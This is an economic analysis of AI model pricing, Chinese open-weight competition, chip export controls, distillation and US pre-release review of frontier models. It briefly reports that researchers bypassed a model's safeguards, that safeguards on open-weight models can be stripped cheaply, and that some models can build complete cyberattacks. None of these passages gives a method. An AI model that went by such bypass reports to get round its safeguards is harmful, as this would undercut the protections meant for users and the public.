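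| Model | Cost per task, Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.045 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, before its price rise | $0.04 |

The figure for GLM-5.3-Flash dates from August and comes from Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The other figures date from July. The announcement also reports a stable cost per task of about $0.20 for the main GLM models, which looks low compared with the $0.32 that Artificial Analysis measured for GLM-5.2.

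American companies have since cut their prices, and those lower prices now limit what the Chinese companies can charge. GPT-6.1 Sol's output price is a third lower than Kimi K3's was at launch. The example session costs 9 cents with GPT-6 Luna. With DeepSeek's small model, V4 Flash, it costs 11 cents, or 22 cents at peak times. A buyer who finds Luna and V4 Flash equally good has no reason to choose V4 Flash on price.

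### How far behind they are

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That gap in capability is about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

The lag is longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. DeepSeek V4 shows the same pattern. V4 roughly matched the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, committed to a set of tests beforehand and found that V4 did worse on some of the reasoning and agent tasks DeepSeek had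 left out. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 was still more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

Estimates of the lag also vary by model and by skill. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2 matched the score of a closed model only 3.4 months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also places Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models in that field. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that the model is about six months behind overall, and adds that a month now represents more progress than it used to.

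The private tests are probably the better guide to prices, because a customer's own work isn't on a public benchmark either. A company that wants to recover its costs through high prices has to do so before a cheap equivalent arrives, and even a lag of eight to ten months doesn't exceed the ten months that GPT-5 would have needed as OpenAI's leading model to earn back its development cost.

### Usage and spending

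Businesses outside China use these models. The coding tool Cursor has built on Moonshot's Kimi. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, earned 60.8 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026) reports that Zhipu has agreed to share revenue with several cloud companies, some of them outside China, that will offer its models.

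Open models' share of usage is much larger than their share of spending. They had about a quarter of the traffic on OpenRouter in December 2025 and cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of similar ability. If that discount applied across all usage, they accounted for about 3 per cent of spending.

Zhipu's test of GLM-5.3-Flash in August is a more extreme example. The company put the model on OpenRouter and another platform under the name Ox-Alpha, and it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, setting a one-day record for OpenRouter. If those tokens were split between cached text, new text and output as in the example session, they would have cost $45 million with Opus 5.5 but $1.7 million at DeepSeek V4 Flash's off-peak prices. For comparison, Anthropic earns about $870 million from usage charges in six days at its third-quarter pace.

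Chinese open-weight models can hold down prices even if they receive only a small share of spending. If OpenAI cuts its price to keep a customer from moving to DeepSeek, DeepSeek's share doesn't change. The 80 per cent cut in Luna's price is probably better evidence of this pressure than the spending figures.

### Zhipu's and MiniMax's accounts

If these companies sell below cost, the limit on prices might last only as long as their investors are willing to fund the losses. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have to publish accounts.

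| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142m | $117m |
| Gross margin | 26% | 18% |
| Research | $317m | $297m |
| Adjusted loss | $292m | $293m |
| Price multiple needed to break even if nobody bought less | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Price multiple needed with an elasticity of one half | 7.8 | 10.8 |

Both Chinese companies charge more than it costs to serve their customers, but they spend more than twice their revenue on research alone. Their price multiples are calculated with the formula used for OpenAI and count pay in shares as a cost. On that basis, OpenAI needed multiples of 2.4 and 4.2 in the third quarter, so they are further than OpenAI from covering their costs.

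Their gross margins are also far below Anthropic's 85 per cent, probably in part because independent hosts compete with them. MiniMax's margin rose from 12 to 18 per cent compared with a year earlier, which the company attributes to more efficient infrastructure. But MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a gross profit of $20.1 million on revenue of $79.0 million for 2025, which implies a margin of about 34 per cent in the second half, so the margin has nearly halved since then.

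Zhipu's overall margin has also been falling, from 56.3 per cent in 2024 to 41.0 per cent in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). Zhipu used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, but in the first half of 2026, 86.5 per cent came from cloud services, where margins are lower.

Within the cloud business, the margin rose from 18.9 per cent in 2025 to 24.6 per cent. Zhipu raised its prices by 83 per cent between January and April, according to a JP Morgan analyst cited by China Daily (2026), and the increase since January had reached 101 per cent by the end of August. The number of tokens it processed grew more than fortyfold over those eight months. Zhipu could double its prices partly because they started far below those of its American rivals. Demand also exceeded its computing capacity, and it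 stopped selling its coding subscription for a while.

Zhipu also says its serving cost per token has fallen by 80 per cent since the start of the year. If prices had doubled and costs had fallen by that much across all its sales, the cloud margin would have risen to about 92 per cent. Most of the change may have come too late to affect the first half, or the lower cost may apply only to some of its chips. The second-half accounts should settle this.

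Research has dominated both companies' spending for some time. Epoch AI compares how they and Anthropic divided their costs in 2025:

| Share of spending, 2025 | Zhipu (first half) | MiniMax (nine months) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research | 59% | 45% | 42% |
| Computing for serving | 3% | 12% | 28% |
| Staff and everything else | 38% | 43% | 30% |
| Research computing per dollar of revenue | $6.80 | $2.70 | $0.90 |

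The Anthropic column relies on leaked projections, but it suggests that Anthropic was ahead of MiniMax mainly in revenue, since research computing took a similar share of spending at both companies.

Zhipu's revenue has since grown quickly. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reports annualised revenue of $1.6 billion in August, which means the company was earning nearly as much in a month as it had in the whole first half. In September it raised its year-end target to $3 billion. At a gross margin of 26 per cent, $3 billion would yield a gross profit of about $790 million a year, enough to cover research, sales and administration at the first half's annual rate of $720 million.

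Those costs are likely to rise, because Zhipu is raising money for a bigger model and more computing. Mo and Baptista report in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* that analysts expect an adjusted profit only by 2028. Competition in China could delay it further. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* names Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot among the rivals cutting prices.

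Neither company is close to running out of money. MiniMax had $1.3 billion at the end of June, enough for more than two years of losses at the first half's rate. Zhipu raised $4 billion in July and arranged about $5 billion more in September, together enough for fifteen years of losses at that rate. By then its shares had fallen about 75 per cent from their peak, so the next round may be harder. These sums are small beside the $45 billion that OpenAI expects to use in 2026 alone.

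### If a maker failed

If DeepSeek closed tomorrow, other companies could keep selling V4 Pro, since they already have the weights. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists the model at DeepSeek's peak prices for new text and output, but at three times DeepSeek's price for cached text. The example session costs $1.00 there instead of 33 cents. If a failure costs $45, the most a buyer would pay for Opus would rise from $4.83 to $5.50. DeepSeek's closure would therefore make little difference to Anthropic's pricing at first.

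Hosts also limit what the maker can charge. Doubleword sells V4 Flash for $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens, less than half of DeepSeek's off-peak prices. Sorting 100,000 emails a day, as in the earlier example, costs $57 with DeepSeek, $30 with GPT-6 Luna and $22 with Doubleword. Doubleword warns that its capacity for immediate answers is limited, so it couldn't take all of DeepSeek's customers at once.

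A developer can soften this competition by delaying publication of a model's weights. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 to subscribers on 23 November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that Zhipu will start selling access by the token after a safety assessment and plans to publish the weights. Until it publishes them, no independent host can undercut Zhipu on GLM-5.4.

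The limit would weaken if nobody paid for successors to today's open-weight models, because the existing ones would fall further behind the best models. If V4 Pro stayed at 80 per cent while the best closed model reached 98, the buyer in the example would pay up to $9.10 for the closed one. V4 Pro would still hold down the price of work it does well today, such as sorting email, but it would set no limit on the price of new kinds of work that it couldn't do.

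Even if Zhipu and MiniMax failed, somebody would probably pay for successors, since Alibaba and ByteDance can fund their models from other businesses. Korinek and Vipra explain why such a company might give a model away. Meta published its Llama models because it made its money from advertising, and because its first model was too far behind the leaders to matter in the market otherwise. Those reasons can disappear once a company catches up and could charge for its model, so open weights are a less dependable source of competition than the current supply suggests.

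### How many developers the market can support

Even without regulation, research costs push the market towards a few leading developers. Suppose staying at the frontier costs $30 billion a year and a developer keeps 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after its other costs. It then needs $50 billion of revenue a year to break even, and a market of $200 billion has room for four developers. Spending on computing for frontier training runs has roughly tripled each year, according to an estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. If research costs tripled while the market only doubled, to $400 billion, each developer would need $150 billion, and there would be room for two.

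A general-purpose model makes this worse for specialists, because its developer can spread one development cost across programming, legal work and customer service. Korinek and Vipra also expect AI developers to merge or ally with suppliers of chips and data and with companies that sell to consumers. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* summarises their concern that such integration could entrench dominant firms unless antitrust rules are clear. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans distinguishes the market for AI's answers from the markets for training data and for the data a model needs to answer a particular question. A company that already stores a customer's email and documents has an advantage in supplying the data for particular questions, and publishing a model's weights doesn't remove that advantage.

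Following the leaders, however, costs far less than leading. Zhipu spent $317 million on research in six months, while OpenAI spent $8.6 billion in the first quarter alone, about 54 times Zhipu's quarterly average. Part of the reason may be distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 was partly made this way. If so, the companies that keep prices down depend on their competitors' research.

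Leaders haven't been secure either. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three top-rated models within 17 months of its founding. In November 2024, users preferred the top-rated model's answers to the fourth-rated model's only 58 per cent of the time, so a customer lost little by switching. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models supplied 69 per cent of the generative AI market, including the 30 per cent that Microsoft sold, and Google had 7 per cent. Three years later, Anthropic earns more than OpenAI, although it was too small to be listed separately in those figures.

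| Annualised revenue, 2026 | Amount | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (October) | $80bn | 61% |
| OpenAI (November) | $50bn | 38% |
| Zhipu (August) | $1.6bn | 1% |

These figures show how concentrated revenue can be while prices are falling, but they aren't full market shares because Google and others don't report comparable numbers. No open model is yet good enough for the hardest work, so prices for that work depend mostly on whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep undercutting one another.

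## Chip export controls and restrictions on Chinese models

Competition from Chinese models holds down American prices. Chinese developers train these models partly on American chips, some of them in rented data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for large rentals of this kind. The rule's stated purpose is national security, but it is also the clearest case so far of government policy raising costs for competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic.

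### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, set out the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who ships an advanced AI chip abroad, or passes one on there, needs a licence if they know the receiving data centre will supply "significant" computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

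Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000, so the threshold equals roughly 330 B200s, less than a thousandth of the number in a one-gigawatt data centre. Renting that many for a year costs $19 million to $26 million at late-2026 rates. By comparison, Zhipu spent $317 million on research in six months.

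The count covers linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a big customer between them. The rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. That would suit serving models much better than training them, because training needs thousands of chips working together.

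The rule isn't a ban, because the bureau will consider licence applications case by case. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt because the bureau considers them less of a threat. These systems also don't compete with ChatGPT or Claude, so exempting them would make as much sense if the rule were meant to protect American model companies.

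A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence to receive chips that Amazon could install in Malaysia without one.

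### What earlier controls left open

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions didn't cover remote use of those chips. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that selling computing over a network wasn't an export, a view it repeated in 2014. A Chinese developer that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

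The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that companies with Chinese parents need a licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world. The guidance didn't require legitimate data-centre operators to halt their existing work.

Meanwhile, the government had made it easier to sell somewhat older chips to China directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The government takes a 25 per cent fee on these sales, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* mentions a 50 per cent cap on volume. If a Chinese buyer paid 25 per cent more for every chip in the earlier gigawatt example, the data centre's yearly cost would rise by about 11 per cent, a real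 handicap but a small one compared with the price gap between Chinese and American models.

### From fewer chips to a longer lag

The rule can weaken the limit that Chinese competition puts on American prices only if three steps occur. Chinese companies must lose computing power, the loss must make their models more expensive or delay their release, and the models must then fall far enough behind that buyers will pay more for American ones. The evidence for the first step is good, but there is less for the later ones.

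SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. At the base computing cost given earlier, $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, that would rent about a gigawatt for one year, or less capacity over a longer contract. Some of this business may return if operators get licences. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

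There is little direct evidence yet that the rule has raised Chinese companies' costs of serving models. Zhipu doubled its prices earlier in 2026 while demand exceeded its computing capacity, which suggests that a shortage could raise prices. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to respond to the rule by training at home and serving customers from abroad. The loss of Chinese tenants makes chips slightly cheaper to rent for everyone else. One index of rents for Nvidia's B300 fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. So the rule may reduce American companies' costs as well as raising those of Chinese companies.

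Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Licences or small rentals might prevent a complete loss. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents its training capacity and prefers overseas suppliers, and that its Kimi K4 model may not arrive until mid-2027.

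Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but has delayed it. One of The Business Times' sources blames the delay partly on American companies' defences against copying, and says the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was only days old when these delays became known, so it can't have caused much of the delay up to then.

Slower releases add less to the lag when buyers can choose among several Chinese developers. Suppose one developer's models are six months behind when they come out. Its latest model is nine months behind on average if it releases one every six months, and twelve months behind if it releases one every twelve months. If four equally good developers staggered their releases evenly, the best available Chinese model would be 6.75 months behind on average with six-month cycles and 7.5 months behind with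 twelve-month cycles.

Chinese models' lag would grow much more if scarce computing made each new model worse. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months. Epoch AI's average since 2023 is already seven months, and only several more releases will show whether the trend has changed.

### Smuggling, Chinese chips and smaller models

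Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, a quarter or more of the computing capacity that forecasters expect OpenAI or Anthropic to have by the end of 2026. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The two governments count differently, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. But servers entering China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI servers.

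PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang now believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The new licence requirement for five countries should make smuggling harder, but Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from China, which Nanos and colleagues note is legal.

Chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers could eventually replace some of what the rule cuts off, though Ahmed describes this hardware as still maturing. The rule is also meant to slow this replacement by leaving foreign factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a Chinese designer falls outside the controls.

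Better designs also reduce the computing a model needs. Zhipu says GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion. If customers find the same on their own work, Zhipu has made up for some of GLM-5.5's delay with a model that is cheaper to run. An American company can use the same techniques once Zhipu publishes them, but it needs them less.

### Measures against distillation

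The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation.

Most measures against distillation are company policy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes those that Anthropic had introduced by October 2026. One prevents customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that can expose a model's reasoning. Another separates older models from newer ones. Anthropic has also refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies since September 2025.

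These defences protect Anthropic's investment in research from competitors who would otherwise get some of the results for the price of tokens. They could matter as much as the chip rule if Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation to keep up. But they can't undo what Chinese developers have learned from past answers, and Anthropic loses revenue from every account it closes.

The government has threatened penalties but imposed none. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that it could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Zhou found that, as of October, the government had not put any company on the Commerce Department's Entity List for such theft.

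### Bans on using Chinese models

No general US law prevents a private company from using a Chinese model. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, but these bans have little effect on prices because they cover so few buyers. Federal policy has been inconsistent. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions a US government website that used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

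| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for sending advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere | In force |
| Licences for large-scale remote use | In force since 19 November; open for comment until 19 January |
| Remote Access Security Act, which would put limits on remote use into statute | Approved 369–22 in the House; not yet law |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models by US companies that use them | Under discussion |
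| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened |
| Blocking distillation and Chinese-owned customers | Company policy |
| Ban on private companies' use of Chinese models | None |

Under the disclosure plan, companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would have to name the Chinese models they use on their websites. Reuters describes the plan as an attempt to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions. The plan could still affect prices, since a company that fears bad publicity may pay more for an American model.

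*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists other options that officials have considered, including limits on government purchases, security warnings and adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List. The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, not what they may download from it, so the paper overstates the effect when it describes a listing as a way to block American access to the laboratories' technology. Zhipu's models are among the best-known alternatives to American ones even though the company is already on the list.

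The committees argue for further action mainly on security grounds. Their report mentions an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had seemed too dangerous for general release. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars.

### Why a ban would affect prices sooner

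A chip limit mostly affects models that Chinese companies haven't trained yet, while a ban on use would remove models that customers already have. The earlier agent session example shows the difference, with the same invented success rates (80 per cent for DeepSeek, 90 for Opus) and a cost of $45 per failure.

| What happens | Most the buyer would pay for Opus |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $4.83 |
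| Scarce chips double DeepSeek's price | $5.16 |
| Next models arrive on time (DeepSeek 90%, Opus 95%) | $2.58 |
| DeepSeek's next model is late (DeepSeek 80%, Opus 95%) | $7.08 |
| A ban leaves GPT-6.1 Sol, at 80%, as the alternative | $5.98 |
| The same ban, and OpenAI doubles Sol's price | $7.46 |

Doubling DeepSeek's price hardly helps Anthropic, because the buyer cares much more about failures than about 33 cents. Delaying DeepSeek's next model helps a great deal, but only after the next Opus is out. A ban immediately raises the limit on what Anthropic can charge, and raises it further if American companies then stop undercutting each other.

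The effect on simple work could be larger in percentage terms. In the email-sorting example, if a ban forced a customer to move from an independent host of DeepSeek's small model to GPT-6 Luna, the customer would pay $30 a day instead of $22, or 36 per cent more. A ban would also remove some of the pressure that led OpenAI to price its small models so low.

Published weights protect buyers from the chip limit. A host in the United States can run DeepSeek V4 Pro on American chips without an export licence, and the rule does not withdraw copies that companies already have. This protection weakens as newer models surpass those already published.

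A ban could reach those hosts, but downloadable weights would still make it hard to enforce. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The House Homeland Security Committee considers such derivatives far harder to trace than the Huawei equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Large companies would probably obey a ban anyway. Customers in other countries could still use Chinese models, so American AI companies would have to keep prices low abroad even if they raised them at home.

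American open-weight models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer, would also hold prices down. The committees doubt that any of them yet matches the Chinese models on price and performance, and their report's first group of recommendations is about building one that does.

Chinese developers and the Chinese government may weaken the limit that Chinese models place on American companies' prices. According to the committees, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Either change would help American companies raise prices, even without action by the US government.

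### Who wanted these measures, and who loses

American AI companies have supported some of these restrictions. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the United States and its allies ban Chinese-made models that endanger users' privacy or security. Anthropic called that year for tighter chip controls, saying that a lead in computing is vital to national security. Nvidia opposed the previous administration's worldwide licensing scheme, arguing that it would weaken American competitiveness and send customers to foreign suppliers. Each company's stated reasons fit its commercial interests, so we can't tell from its position alone which mattered more.

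The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the November rule. Companies may still have influenced it, but the rule also hurts powerful American companies. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in South-East Asia that they can't deliver servers already on order. Nvidia loses Chinese demand, though it can sell most of the chips to other buyers while supply is short. The owners of half-empty data centres in Malaysia have a harder problem, since they have already bought the chips and now need tenants from elsewhere.

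A ban on using Chinese models would hurt a different group. Airbnb says it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs its few Chinese ones through American providers, so it could probably switch fairly easily. Switching would be harder for Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. It would have to repeat that work on another base model, or pay OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell competing coding tools, for more of the tokens its customers use.

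## US review of frontier models before release

Export law can restrict finished models as well as the chips used to train them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after they went on sale. Two weeks later OpenAI withheld GPT-5.6 from the public at the White House's request. Unlike chip controls, which mostly hurt Chinese rivals, these measures reduced the leading American companies' own sales. Some critics still expect those companies to benefit in the long run, because newcomers may find the review harder to pass.

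### From the June order to the August framework

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets selected cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small group |
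| 30 June | The department withdraws its restrictions, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |
| 4 August | Officials go through the finished review framework with invited companies |

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Because these partners would get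 the model first, the public could wait longer than 30 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic without using this framework, which wasn't finished. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) says the department used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence, without first issuing a general rule. Export law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered foreign users in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

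The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't sort its users by nationality that quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need a way to sort users by nationality.

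The government was worried about a method Amazon researchers had found for bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the company had "refused to fix" the problem. Anthropic then added a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, and the department withdrew its letter.

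According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to restrict a model before launch, which the government had never asked of an American AI company. The request was not a legal order. Around 20 organisations got early access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Altman said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

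### Voluntary review and de facto licensing

The order includes a clause against using Section 3 to create mandatory licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the full launch of GPT-5.6, a White House official said "no such permission is required or granted". But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

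Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing. He argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but a company that has watched the government switch off a competitor's best product will treat a request as an order. Conner makes this case in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the legal site Lawfare, and more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

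The June letter probably doesn't legally contradict the order's promise not to require licences, though Conner sees it as a stark contradiction. The promise limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 preserves agencies' other legal powers, including export controls. But in practice, a company that declines a voluntary review can still receive a compulsory letter the day after launch. If a company launched a covered model without review and suffered no penalty, that would be good evidence that the system is voluntary.

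The America First Policy Institute defends the administration's framework, arguing that it standardises something companies already did, since OpenAI had its own programme for giving trusted defenders early access. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept some government role but object to this one. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI warns against making this kind of access process "the long-term default".

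The framework is hard to judge because the White House hasn't published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials haven't revealed the classified threshold or how they choose trusted partners, and Conner asks whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing for information. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release any in early November.

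### What a 30-day delay costs

A delay costs a developer most when rivals keep to their own timetable, because the model then loses days at the start of its life and gains none at the end. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about 126 days, so a 30-day delay would have removed 24 per cent of them. Other assumptions give smaller losses:

| How the model earns | Share of its earnings lost to a 30-day delay |
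|---|---|
| Steady income for four months, then a successor replaces it on a fixed date | 24% |
| Income halves every twelve weeks, as frontier models' market share did on OpenRouter | 22% |
| Steady income for a year, then nothing | 8% |
| Every rival waits 30 days too, so all sales start later | Under 1% (interest at 10% a year) |

These are shares of what the new model would earn. The company itself loses less, because it can keep selling the previous model. GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it made a gross profit of about $2 billion, and 24 per cent of that is roughly $480 million. If the previous line-up would have earned four fifths as much in the same month, OpenAI would have lost about $95 million. To recover that over the remaining 96 days, it would have had to raise prices by 2 per cent, assuming nobody bought less. With nothing else to sell, it would have had to raise them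 by about 10 per cent.

The two delays in June took up similar shares of the time each model could have been on sale before it was replaced. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in preview before its full release, or 19 per cent of the 69 days it could have had before OpenAI replaced it as its top model with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of the 84 days before Fable 5.1 replaced it, or 23 per cent. A full 30-day delay would have taken up 43 per cent of GPT-5.6's time.

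Part of a review can overlap with work that companies do anyway. OpenAI spent several weeks testing GPT-5.6's safeguards before the preview, and Anthropic had worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards. But in August officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible, so less of the review can overlap with that work.

The framework could also slow work on the next model, because it limits employees' access to a model under review. Anthropic states in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a new model would make researchers 20 per cent faster, going without it for 30 days would set the company back by about six days' worth of ordinary research.

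Releases have remained frequent since August. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol, so either their reviews overlapped or at least one did not get a full 30-day review.

### What the withdrawal cost Anthropic

No separate figure has been published for the revenue Anthropic lost, but we can estimate it roughly. Sacra put the company's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July, so we assume it was $60 billion during the suspension. Anthropic would then have taken in about $3.1 billion over the 19 days, including about $2.5 billion in usage charges. If Fable would have supplied a fifth of those charges, and customers instead bought the same number of tokens from Claude Opus 4.8 at half the price, Anthropic lost about $250 million, or 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue.

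A fifth is probably too high for a model that had been on sale for three days. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* also reports that subscribers were due to get Fable at no extra cost until 22 June, so Anthropic lost almost no revenue from them for the first ten days. The loss would be larger if some customers had switched to OpenAI instead of Opus.

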